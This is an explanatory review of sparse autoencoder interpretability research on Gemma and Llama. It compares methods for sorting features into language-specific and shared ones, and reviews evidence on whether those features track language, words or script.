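# Language-specific and language-agnostic sparse autoencoder features in Gemma and Llama

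## Sparse autoencoders and the open feature sets for Gemma and Llama

Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are families of large language models whose weights anyone can download. They were trained mostly on English text but can also process and write many other languages. Because the weights are open, researchers can record the numbers inside the network while it processes the same sentence in French, Thai or Arabic, and try to work out which numbers depend on the language and which on the meaning.

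A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature is one of these directions, together with a number measuring how active it is on a given piece of text. Some features follow a single language. For example, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B with a high average activation on Chinese and a very low one on the nine other languages tested. Other features are active regardless of language. Many of those seem to respond only to punctuation and white space, according to *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026).

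A feature is language-specific if a stated rule assigns it to one of the tested languages. It is shared if it is active on, or has a causal effect on, two or more of them, and language-agnostic if this is true for all of them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token, while a Korean word may break into several. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B (the "8B" means eight billion parameters) uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

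The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block works on each token separately. In its simplest form the feed-forward block computes

$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_2,$$

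where $\mathbf{x}$ is the incoming vector and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ is a neuron. It takes one weighted sum of the incoming vector, and the size of the result sets how much of one fixed direction the block adds to the residual stream. (Llama 3.2 uses a gated version with an extra multiplication, which leaves this picture intact.)

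Researchers can attach an SAE to either the residual stream or the output of one block, and the choice affects what its features mean. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and notes that a single block usually contributes only a small fraction of it. A residual-stream feature therefore reflects everything the model has computed up to that layer, while a feature in a feed-forward block's output reflects only what that block has added.

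### Language neurons and their limits

The first searches for language-specific parts of models looked at neurons. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran text in several languages through a model and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron had a value above zero in each language. They kept the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or a few languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, point out that a neuron could pass this test while being active for several languages. Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to find neurons whose values distinguish one language from the rest. Tang's and Kojima's groups both then steered the language of the output by changing the neurons they had found.

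Also in 2024, Wendler and colleagues studied whole layers of Llama 2, a model trained mainly on English. According to Wong and colleagues, they found that the middle layers map text from any language into a space of concepts aligned with English, and that the later layers move towards the tokens of the target language. Their method applies the model's final conversion from vectors to words at earlier layers, to see which words an intermediate vector would produce. Deng and colleagues object that activations are distributed differently from layer to layer, so this early readout often has large errors in all but the last few layers. This objection applies directly to the claim about the middle layers, but it doesn't explain why the errors would favour English.

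Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active in unrelated contexts. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis for why this happens, which is superposition. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so if the model represents more than $d$ concepts, their directions have to overlap.

Suppose a layer has just two neurons, so every activation is a point in a plane, and the layer has to represent three concepts, which are that the word is plural, that the text is French and that the text is Chinese. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart, such as (0, 1) for plural, (−0.87, −0.5) for French and (0.87, −0.5) for Chinese. The second neuron then has a nonzero value for all three concepts, so it can't be interpreted on its own. But the directions are still distinct, and when only one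 concept is present, the activation points in that concept's direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover those directions without anyone telling it what they are. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

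The input $\mathbf{x}$ is an activation from the language model. The encoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ with one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. For Llama 3.1 8B, the input has 4,096 entries, and a typical dictionary has 131,072 features.

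In the two-neuron example, an SAE could hold all three directions. Suppose its encoder measures how far the activation points along each of them, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A plural word gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5 before ReLU, and 1, 0 and 0 after it, so the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. A plural word in a French text gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1 before ReLU, so the correct two features are active, but at half strength. The interference gets worse when more concepts are present at once, so the method only works if features are sparse, meaning that each token involves a small part of the dictionary.

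There are three common ways to enforce that. The SAEs that researchers first trained on language models, in 2023, added an L1 penalty to the training objective:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|.$$

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error and the right-hand term penalizes feature activity, with $\lambda$ setting their relative weight. Because the activity penalty grows with the size of an activation, it also suppresses features that should be strongly active.

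TopK drops the L1 penalty and instead keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. The research group EleutherAI considers TopK better than L1 in every respect and chose not to support L1 in its library for training SAEs.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. Activations above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. Training penalizes the number of active features, called L0, regardless of how large their activations are. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets that number vary from token to token. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier tests had shown a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction fidelity, which is how closely the SAE's output matches its input.

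If four features have the values 1.5, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3 before the final step, plain ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with $K=1$ leaves only the first, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 leaves the first two. So whether a feature is active on Thai text depends partly on the type of SAE, and this affects any selection rule that counts how often a feature is above zero.

SAE features are active on far fewer tokens than neurons are. Tang and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each language on which each neuron of Llama 2 70B was active, and the 95th percentile of those shares was 0.505. Andrylie and colleagues computed the same figure for SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B and got 0.0007, less than one token in a thousand.

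A learned direction does not necessarily correspond to something the model uses. For that reason, Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entries "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the model is supposed to represent. Most of the work on languages calls the entries features, which is convenient but blurs this distinction.

### The open feature sets

Training good SAEs takes a lot of computing power and storage. For Gemma Scope, their suite for Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. They produced over 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. Few academic groups could repeat that, so they download SAEs that have already been trained.

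The successor suite covers Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe how they built it. Google DeepMind announced the suite publicly on 19 December 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Gemma Scope 2*). The most complete set for a Llama model is *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, credits it to the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. EleutherAI has released several smaller sets, including *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*.

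| Feature set | Layers and sites | Features per dictionary | Sparsity | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 2B and 9B) | All layers; residual stream, attention output, feed-forward output | 16,384 and 65,536 (2B); 16,384 and 131,072 (9B); up to about 1 million at a few layers | JumpReLU | Same mix as Gemma 1's pretraining text | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma 3, 270M to 27B) | All layers; same three sites | 16,384 and 262,144; up to about 1 million at four layers | JumpReLU | Same mix as Gemma 3's pretraining text; chat data for the chat versions | McDougall and colleagues |
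| Llama Scope (Llama 3.1 8B) | All 32 layers; four sites | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK (K = 50), converted to JumpReLU after training | SlimPajama | *Llama Scope* |
| EleutherAI (Llama 3 8B) | Residual stream, one SAE per layer | 131,072 | TopK | RedPajama | EleutherAI |
| EleutherAI (Llama 3.2 1B) | All 16 layers; feed-forward output | 131,072 | TopK (K = 32) | RedPajama-v2 | Andrylie and colleagues |

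The two Google suites offer several versions of each SAE at different levels of sparsity, so "the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12" could refer to any of several SAEs. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Both suites contain some transcoders, which are related networks that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input.

In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a second penalty aimed at features that are active on a large share of all tokens. This could matter for language features in particular, because a feature for a whole language ought to be active on a large share of that language's tokens. If Thai is rare in the training text, a Thai feature stays rare overall and largely escapes the penalty, but an English feature would not. McDougall and colleagues do not report testing this.

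Among EleutherAI's other sets, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* had finished training only at layer 24 when its description was posted, and the remaining layers were early checkpoints. *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* covers only two feed-forward blocks, at layers 23 and 29, which is too few to show where in the network a kind of feature occurs. The Llama 3.2 1B set is complete, and its training text, mainly English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, is more multilingual than the mostly English text used to train the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

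Deng and colleagues used residual-stream SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Wong and colleagues used Gemma Scope 2 for the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, along with Llama Scope. Andrylie and colleagues mainly used EleutherAI's set for Llama 3.2 1B, and checked some results on Gemma Scope's feed-forward dictionaries. When these groups disagree about a layer or a feature count, they have often used different models, sites and types of SAE.

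### Feature sets for newer models

As of December 2026, Gemma 4 has feature sets too, though they are patchier and come from outside Google. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation page still listed the Gemma 3 suite as current. Chanin, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, offers a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B, and Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page lists a dictionary from the same June 2026 release for layer 17 of the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. Two community projects, both using TopK, cover every layer of a Gemma 4 model. *gemma-loupe* has 49,152 features for each of the 35 layers of Gemma 4 E2B, and Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, has 43,008 for each of the 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B.

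It is unclear how reliable these dictionaries are. The release that includes Chanin's dictionaries also has three for the base version of Gemma 4 E4B, the model before it was trained as a chat assistant. The Hugging Face user atawfeek, in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, tried them on the chat version and measured the share of variance they explained, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. On ordinary text the scores were −1008, −268 and −69. A short round of further training on the chat model's activations raised them to between 0.81 and 0.87. Nobody had tested the retrained versions on multilingual text, so a study of languages would have to do that first.

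The newest Llama model with an open feature set appears to be Llama 3.3 70B. The company Goodfire released an SAE for one layer of it, alongside one for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Parallel text

To show that a feature is specific to a language, a researcher has to compare its activity across languages. Ordinary text makes this comparison unreliable because Thai and German web pages, for example, differ in subject as well as language. A feature that responds to Bangkok place names would look Thai-specific on these pages even if it responded to the same names in a German travel guide.

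A parallel corpus, which holds the same sentences in many languages, removes most of this problem. The standard one is FLORES. Its FLORES-200 version has translations of English sentences into 200 languages, and the later FLORES+ covers slightly more. Deng and colleagues used ten of these languages: English, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Thai, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Since each sentence means nearly the same thing in all ten, a feature that is strongly active in only one is probably responding to the language.

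Parallel text is an imperfect control. The sentences were originally written in English, so the Thai text, for example, is a translation, and its subjects come from English sources. Translations also do not line up token by token, so researchers compare averages over whole sentences. Parallel text is also weaker evidence for shared features than it seems, because a feature that is active on a sentence in all ten languages may represent the sentence's meaning or may be responding to the full stop. Wong and colleagues add that parallel text is costly to produce and missing for some domains, and their own method does not use it.

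### Cross-entropy loss and perplexity

A feature's activity alone cannot show that it affects the model's predictions. To test that, researchers change the feature and measure how much worse the model predicts text, usually with cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions. If a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the three values are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

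Researchers can also use this measure to grade the SAEs, by replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the loss rises. Lieberum and colleagues found that the rise is consistently larger for residual-stream SAEs than for SAEs on a single block's output, as expected if everything downstream depends on the residual stream.

Perplexities are not comparable across languages. On FLORES+, Andrylie and colleagues measured 40.09 for Llama 3.2 1B in English, 61.50 in Turkish and 9.92 in Hindi. The model was trained mostly on English, so the low Hindi figure probably arises because the vocabulary breaks Hindi words into many small tokens, and the later pieces of a word are easy to guess from the earlier ones. Researchers can compare changes within each language, but the unit still matters. Adding 0.1 to the loss raises the English perplexity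 by more than four points, from 40.09 to about 44.3, but the Hindi one by only about one point, from 9.92 to about 11.0. Deng and colleagues and Wong and colleagues report changes in loss, while Andrylie and colleagues report perplexity, so readers need to convert their numbers before comparing them.

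## How features are sorted into language-specific and shared

SAE features have no labels, so researchers sort them by running text in several languages through the model and comparing how each feature behaves. Deng and colleagues, Andrylie and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues each use a different rule, and the same feature can count as language-specific under one rule and shared under another.

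The table illustrates the difference with an invented example in four languages. For each feature and language, it gives the mean activation over all of the language's tokens and the share of those tokens on which the feature is active.

| Invented feature | Measure | Spanish | Portuguese | Thai | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean activation (rounded) | 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | Share of tokens | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
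| B | Mean activation (rounded) | 30 | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Share of tokens | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Feature A follows Spanish. Feature B is almost as active on Portuguese as on Spanish, so most people would call it shared.

### Difference in mean activation

Deng and colleagues score each feature $s$ for each language $L$ by

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L,$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's mean activation on text in language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ is the average of its mean activations in the other languages, with each language counting equally. For Spanish, Feature A scores 30 − (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 29, and Feature B scores 30 − (28 + 1 + 1)/3 = 20.

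They then rank all the features in a layer by this score, separately for each language, and treat those at the top as language-specific, without setting a cutoff. Feature B, with a score of 20, would rank near the top of the Spanish list in most dictionaries. It would also rank high for Portuguese, where it scores about 17.

This happens with real features too. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that ranks second for French is also one of the top two for Spanish.

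Testing more languages makes the problem worse. If Feature B had a mean activation of 1 in six further languages, its average over the nine non-Spanish languages would be (28 + 8)/9 = 4, and its score would rise from 20 to 26. The score also depends on the size of a feature's activations. A feature with a mean of 3 on Thai and 0 everywhere else would score only 3, although it is more specific than A or B. So the rule is good at finding features that are strongly active on a language, but those features may also be active on other languages.

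Deng and colleagues computed the scores from the first 100 FLORES sentences in each of their ten languages, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For most languages one feature scored far above the rest, and for some a second also stood out. The team also compared the top four features with one randomly chosen feature, whose score was close to zero. This is a weak control because nearly all the features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given text. The steep drop in score after the first feature is better evidence that the top feature is unusual.

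### Entropy of activation probabilities

SAE-LAPE, the method of Andrylie and colleagues, ignores how strong an activation is and counts only how often it occurs. It adapts the method that Tang and colleagues used for neurons (LAPE stands for "language activation probability entropy"). For each feature, $p^k$ is the share of language $k$'s tokens on which the feature is active. Dividing each share by the sum over all languages gives a probability distribution $p'^k$, and its entropy is

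$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k} p'^k \ln p'^k.$$

The entropy is 0 if the feature is active in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of languages (about 1.39 for four), if the feature is equally frequent in all of them.

Feature A's shares of 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 add up to 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 gives a distribution of 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625, with an entropy of about 0.82. Feature B's distribution is 0.48, 0.44, 0.04 and 0.04, with an entropy of about 0.97. By this measure, A is only slightly more language-specific than B.

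Entropy alone would not be enough to sort features. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of tokens in both Spanish and Portuguese, and never in Thai or Korean. Its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower than Feature A's, even though it plainly belongs to two languages. Andrylie and colleagues therefore use thresholds to assign features to languages:

1. In at least one language, the feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
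2. The feature then belongs to every language in which its share of active tokens is at least 50% of its highest share.
3. A feature that belongs to exactly one language is language-specific, and one that belongs to two or more is shared.

The highest share for both invented features is 0.6, so the threshold in the second step is 0.3. Feature A exceeds it only in Spanish. Feature B exceeds it in Spanish and Portuguese, so SAE-LAPE assigns it to both languages if it also passes the first step.

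The first step keeps only features that are active throughout a language's text. It would exclude a feature for one rare Thai suffix, even if that feature were active only in Thai text.

Under the second step, a "language-specific" feature can still be active in every other language, as long as it is less than half as frequent there. For example, feature 5889 in layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B counts as English-specific. It is active on 18.3% of English tokens, so its share in each of the other 14 languages only has to stay below about 9%. Its entropy is 1.901, equal to that of a feature equally frequent in about 6.7 languages ($e^{1.901} \approx 6.7$). Feature 125019 in layer 10, which counts as Korean-specific, has an entropy of only 0.155 and is close to exclusive to Korean. Most of the features that SAE-LAPE selects have low entropy, but Andrylie and colleagues state no maximum.

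The comparison between languages is also less reliable because the mix of text varies. Each language has 1,000 to 3,000 examples, drawn from the multilingual datasets FLORES+, PAWS-X and XNLI. The English examples come from all three, but the Korean ones come only from FLORES+ and PAWS-X. XNLI contains transcribed conversation, so a feature that responds to conversation in any language could look more specific to English than it is.

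### Filtering with random tokens

LangFIR, the method of Wong and colleagues, needs text in only one language. They guessed that features for punctuation and white space would also be active on meaningless strings of tokens, and could be filtered out that way. The method works as follows:

1. Take a set of sentences in the target language. For each one, generate a sequence of about the same length by drawing tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
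2. Run both sets through the model, and record which features are active on at least one token of each sequence.
3. Keep the features that are active on a large enough share of the real sentences, and discard those that are also active on a large enough share of the random sequences.

If $\rho_j^{\text{lang}}$ and $\rho_j^{\text{rand}}$ are the shares of real and random sequences on which feature $j$ is active, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the language-specific set is

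$$S_{\text{spec}} = \{j : \rho_j^{\text{lang}} \ge \tau\} \setminus \{j : \rho_j^{\text{rand}} \ge \tau\}.$$

In their main analysis, Wong and colleagues used 100 sentences and set $\tau$ to 1, so a feature had to be active on every sentence. The same threshold applies to the random sequences used to filter features out, so a feature active on 99 of those 100 sequences would not be removed. The exact value of $\tau$ seems to matter little, since the number of selected features was stable for any value from 0.8 upwards.

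The filter removes nearly all of the features that pass the first test. A sentence counts towards that test if the feature is active on just one token, so a feature for full stops passes in almost any language. On Llama 3.1 8B, close to 100% of the features that were active on every real sentence were also active on every random sequence. When Wong and colleagues used the unfiltered features to switch the model's output language, their success rate fell by a factor of about 18.

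LangFIR uses no Portuguese text when searching for Spanish features. If the invented features A and B are both active on every Spanish sentence, and each is inactive on at least one random sequence, LangFIR labels both as Spanish-specific. It could select B again when run on Portuguese text.

A feature that responds to coherent text in any language, but not to random tokens, would also be wrongly classified as specific to each language. This is a realistic worry because AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a similar contrast, between sentences and strings of non-words, to find the parts of a model that respond to natural language in general.

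To check their results against other languages, Wong and colleagues took the top feature for each of five languages (English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese) and measured its activity on all five. Four of the features were strongly active on their own language and close to zero on the rest, while the English one was barely active on any. The top features are therefore not general text detectors. But Portuguese was the only Romance language in the group, so the check does not cover features that Portuguese shares with Spanish.

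They also tried real text in place of the random tokens. For steering the output language, text from eleven other languages worked slightly better on all three of their models. English text worked better on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 1B but clearly worse on Gemma 3 4B. Random tokens seem to be a reasonable substitute when no other text is available, but text in related languages is the better choice when it is.

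### How many features each rule finds

| | Mean difference | SAE-LAPE | LangFIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Deng and colleagues | Andrylie and colleagues | Wong and colleagues |
| What it measures | Average strength | Share of tokens, share of examples | Share of sentences |
| Text needed | All tested languages | All tested languages | Target language only |
| Cutoff | None; a ranking | 10% of tokens, 98% of examples, 50% of the maximum | Every sentence, but not every random sequence |
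| Invented Feature B | High on the Spanish list | Spanish and Portuguese | Spanish, if it passes the filter |
| Yield | Usually one dominant feature per language and layer | 540 specific and 503 shared in all layers of Llama 3.2 1B | Usually fewer than five per language in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B |

The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B hold about two million features in total, so SAE-LAPE assigned only about one in 2,000 to any language. Most of the rest were too rare to pass the frequency thresholds, and may still be language-specific or shared. For example, a feature for the city of Paris might be active on mentions of Paris in all 15 languages, but it would never reach 10% of tokens. The figure of 503 is therefore not an estimate of how many features the model's languages share.

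The shared features that SAE-LAPE found follow language families to some extent. Andrylie and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of languages by dividing the number of shared features that both languages have by the number that at least one of them has. The Romance languages overlapped heavily with one another, as did Russian and Bulgarian, and English overlapped most with German.

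It is tempting to put the three yields on one scale. Spread over 16 layers and 15 languages, the 540 language-specific features come to a little over two per language per layer, which looks like good agreement with "one dominant feature" and "fewer than five". But the agreement may be a coincidence, for several reasons:

- A ranking has no natural count. Deng and colleagues could have reported one feature per language or fifty, depending on where they stopped.
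- Unlike Andrylie and colleagues, the other two groups searched the residual stream, which can carry information about the language through many layers. The SAE for each of those layers may have its own feature for it, so adding up features over layers could count the same thing many times.
- The type of SAE affects which features count as active, and the groups did not all use the same type.
- The choice of languages matters for the rules that compare them. Adding Portuguese to a test set can turn a Spanish-specific feature into a shared one under SAE-LAPE, though nothing in the model has changed.

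A better comparison would apply all three rules to the same dictionary and the same languages, and see which features they agree on.

### Identifying the language of a text

If the sorting is right, the selected features should distinguish languages in new text. Andrylie and colleagues tested this on WiLI-2018, a set of Wikipedia paragraphs for language identification. For each language, their classifier counts how many times that language's features are active across all tokens and layers, then picks the language with the highest count. They compared it with fastText, a small text classifier from 2017, and with a version that counts language-specific neurons instead of features.

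On Llama 3.2 1B, the SAE features did slightly worse than fastText, and the neurons did poorly. On Gemma 2, the SAE features were 92.4% accurate for the 2B model and 91.7% for the 9B model, compared with 98.3% for fastText. The neurons scored 89.8% and 92.2%, so they did slightly better than the SAE features on the 9B model.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the texts assigned to a language are really in it) with recall (how many of the language's texts the classifier finds).

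| F1 score | SAE features, Gemma 2 2B | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.177 | 0.000 | 0.918 |
| Italian | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.981 |
| Turkish | 0.861 | 0.643 | 0.994 |
| Lowest of the other 12 languages | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.966 |

The features do about as well as fastText for 12 of the 15 languages. Some of these, such as Thai and Korean, are easy to identify because they have their own scripts, so a feature that detects the script is enough. But the features also separate Spanish from Portuguese and Russian from Bulgarian, which is better evidence that they track the language.

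The classifier's failures come mostly from English. The features recognised Turkish and Italian well, but the classifier also assigned many English texts to those languages, which is the main reason for their low scores. With the 9B model, it did not identify a single English text correctly. It found every Turkish text, but fewer than half of the texts it labelled Turkish were Turkish. Given how few mistakes it made on the other languages, it must have labelled at least 85% of the English texts Turkish. By the same arithmetic, with the 2B model it must have labelled at least 70% of the English texts Italian or Turkish. Andrylie and colleagues suggest instead that the low Turkish scores reflect the models' limited ability in Turkish, and that the 9B model does better on Italian because it is larger, but the classifier's recall on Italian was 96% with both models.

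The likely cause is that the classifier adds up active features without correcting for how many features each language has, so it can choose a language with many features on weak evidence. English has the fewest features of the 15 languages in both Gemma models. Andrylie and colleagues recognise this bias and think JumpReLU makes it worse because it doesn't limit the number of features active on a token.

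The bias can also affect Llama. The Llama classifier mislabeled a German sentence as Russian. The sentence is about a Russian chess player and gives her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The Cyrillic letters and the Russian name activated Russian features, and Llama 3.2 1B has 26 Russian-specific features but 13 German-specific ones. Dividing each language's count by its number of features might help, but Andrylie and colleagues leave corrections to future work.

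### Why English is an exception

English is a problem for all three rules. Deng and colleagues set it aside after the initial ranking, reasoning that it is the main language of most models and often behaves differently from the others. Wong and colleagues found fewer features for English than for other languages, and the top English feature had a mean activation near zero. When they ablated the English features to check the sorting, the model's predictions barely changed.

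One explanation, from Wong and colleagues, is that when a model is trained mostly on English, its representations of general concepts may be entangled with English, so an SAE can isolate little that is specific to English. In support, they found that the features they had not assigned to any language were active on all five languages, but noticeably more so on English.

Another possible explanation is the text used to train the SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B, which is 74% English. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on so much English learns many narrow English features instead of a few broad ones, and that the narrow features fail the frequency thresholds. German, Spanish, French and Italian, the other main languages in that text, also have fewer language-specific features than any of the remaining ten languages.

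Entanglement with English alone does not easily explain this pattern. The evidence favours the explanation based on the SAE's training text, at least for this model. Close relatives in the test set could also produce the pattern by turning some Spanish, French and Italian features into shared ones, but Portuguese has the same relatives, is not among the main training languages, and still has more language-specific features than any of those three. Training a new SAE on equal amounts of each language would test the training-text explanation directly.

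LangFIR may also have its own problem with English. The vocabulary of a mostly English model contains many English words and word pieces, so a sequence of random tokens is likely to include several. A feature that responds to English words could therefore be active on every random sequence, in which case the filter would discard it. The experiments with other filters do not settle this, because English was not one of the twelve target languages.

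### Three meanings of "language-agnostic"

Researchers also disagree about what counts as the opposite of language-specific. "Language-agnostic" can mean that a feature is active on all the tested languages. Under SAE-LAPE, this means that the feature's activation frequency in each of the 15 languages is at least half its highest frequency in any of them.

Wong and colleagues call features language-agnostic if they are consistently active on random tokens. Their examples come from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Feature 2618 is active on 88% of all tokens, and feature 3157 responds to formatted headings and punctuation. This definition leaves out much of what people usually hope to find in language-agnostic features. A feature for plural nouns in every language, or for a particular idea, may need real sentences to become active, so random tokens would not reveal it. The definition may also include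 language-specific features, such as the English ones above.

Under the third, causal meaning, the model uses the feature when it processes any of the languages. Some researchers select such features by their causal influence on a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Andrylie and colleagues ran a simpler test on the features that SAE-LAPE had assigned to all 15 languages. They suppressed these features by subtracting 0.4 times each feature's maximum activation along its direction, and perplexity rose in every language. They describe the effect as uniform across languages, but it looks less uniform after conversion to cross-entropy loss, which rose by about 0.09 in English and 0.23 in Turkish. Subtracting the features does damage in all 15 languages, but the test can't show that they do the same job in each.

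## What language-specific features respond to

A feature that is active on Hindi and almost nothing else could be responding to the Hindi language, particular Hindi words, or only the Devanagari script. Ordinary Hindi text contains all three, so researchers can't use it alone to determine which one activates the feature. They have therefore put foreign words into sentences, rewritten texts in another script, and scrambled the words in texts to see which features stay active.

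### Foreign nouns in a Spanish sentence

Deng and colleagues used code-switching, or mixing languages within one text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, each ending in a noun, and made eight versions of every sentence by swapping the noun for its equivalent in other languages. For example, an English sentence about a museum visit ends in "gallery" in one version and in the Spanish "galería" in another. They measured language-specific features on the final noun, with and without the words before it.

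In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was barely active on French and Korean nouns standing alone. It was more active on the same nouns after a Spanish beginning, though still less than on Spanish nouns in that position. The French and Korean features were weaker on nouns in their own languages after a Spanish beginning than on those nouns alone. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. Deng and colleagues saw similar patterns with Japanese and Thai beginnings, and in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

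The noun is the same with and without the Spanish words before it, so a feature that only detected particular words would activate equally on it in both cases. Attention brings information from the earlier words to the noun, and each layer can add more, which fits the stronger effect in deeper layers.

It's less clear whether the features follow the language of the text so far or the language the model expects next. In a Spanish sentence the two are usually the same, even after a French noun. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined Alibaba's Qwen models, which sometimes switch to Chinese unexpectedly. In all five models tested, the activity of a Chinese feature, measured before the SAE sets small values to zero, rose gradually over the tokens before the switch and peaked at the switch. Since the rise begins before the first Chinese token, the feature seems to follow, at least partly, the language the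 model expects next.

Deng and colleagues' experiment is small, with each average for French nouns in Spanish sentences based on only five nouns. A noun alone is also an odd baseline, because any preceding text might cause part of the drop in the French feature's activation.

Deng and colleagues suggest that French nouns changed more because French resembles Spanish. But the shared alphabet could also explain this, since a French noun can look like a Spanish word and a noun in Korean letters can't. Vietnamese nouns would help separate the two explanations, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters but is unrelated to Spanish.

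### Romanised text

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated language from script by romanising text (rewriting it in Latin letters). They studied feed-forward neurons and features from EleutherAI and Gemma Scope SAEs in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. They describe this as an analysis of feed-forward blocks, but the EleutherAI SAEs they name for Llama 3 8B were trained on the residual stream.

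The experiment worked as follows:

1. They took the same FLORES+ sentences in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish.
2. They romanised the non-Latin texts with ICU, a standard software library that converts letters by fixed rules. One version kept the diacritics, as in "hindī", and the other removed them, as in "hindi".
3. They selected neurons and features separately for the native text and for each romanised version. For features they used SAE-LAPE, the frequency-based rule, but a feature belonged only to languages where its share of active tokens was at least 80% of its highest share, instead of 50%.
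4. They compared the selected sets by their Jaccard similarity.

For two sets $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the measure of overlap that Andrylie and colleagues applied to pairs of languages. If native Hindi gives 40 features, romanised Hindi gives 30, and 10 are in both sets, there are 60 different features in total and the similarity is 10/60, or about 0.17.

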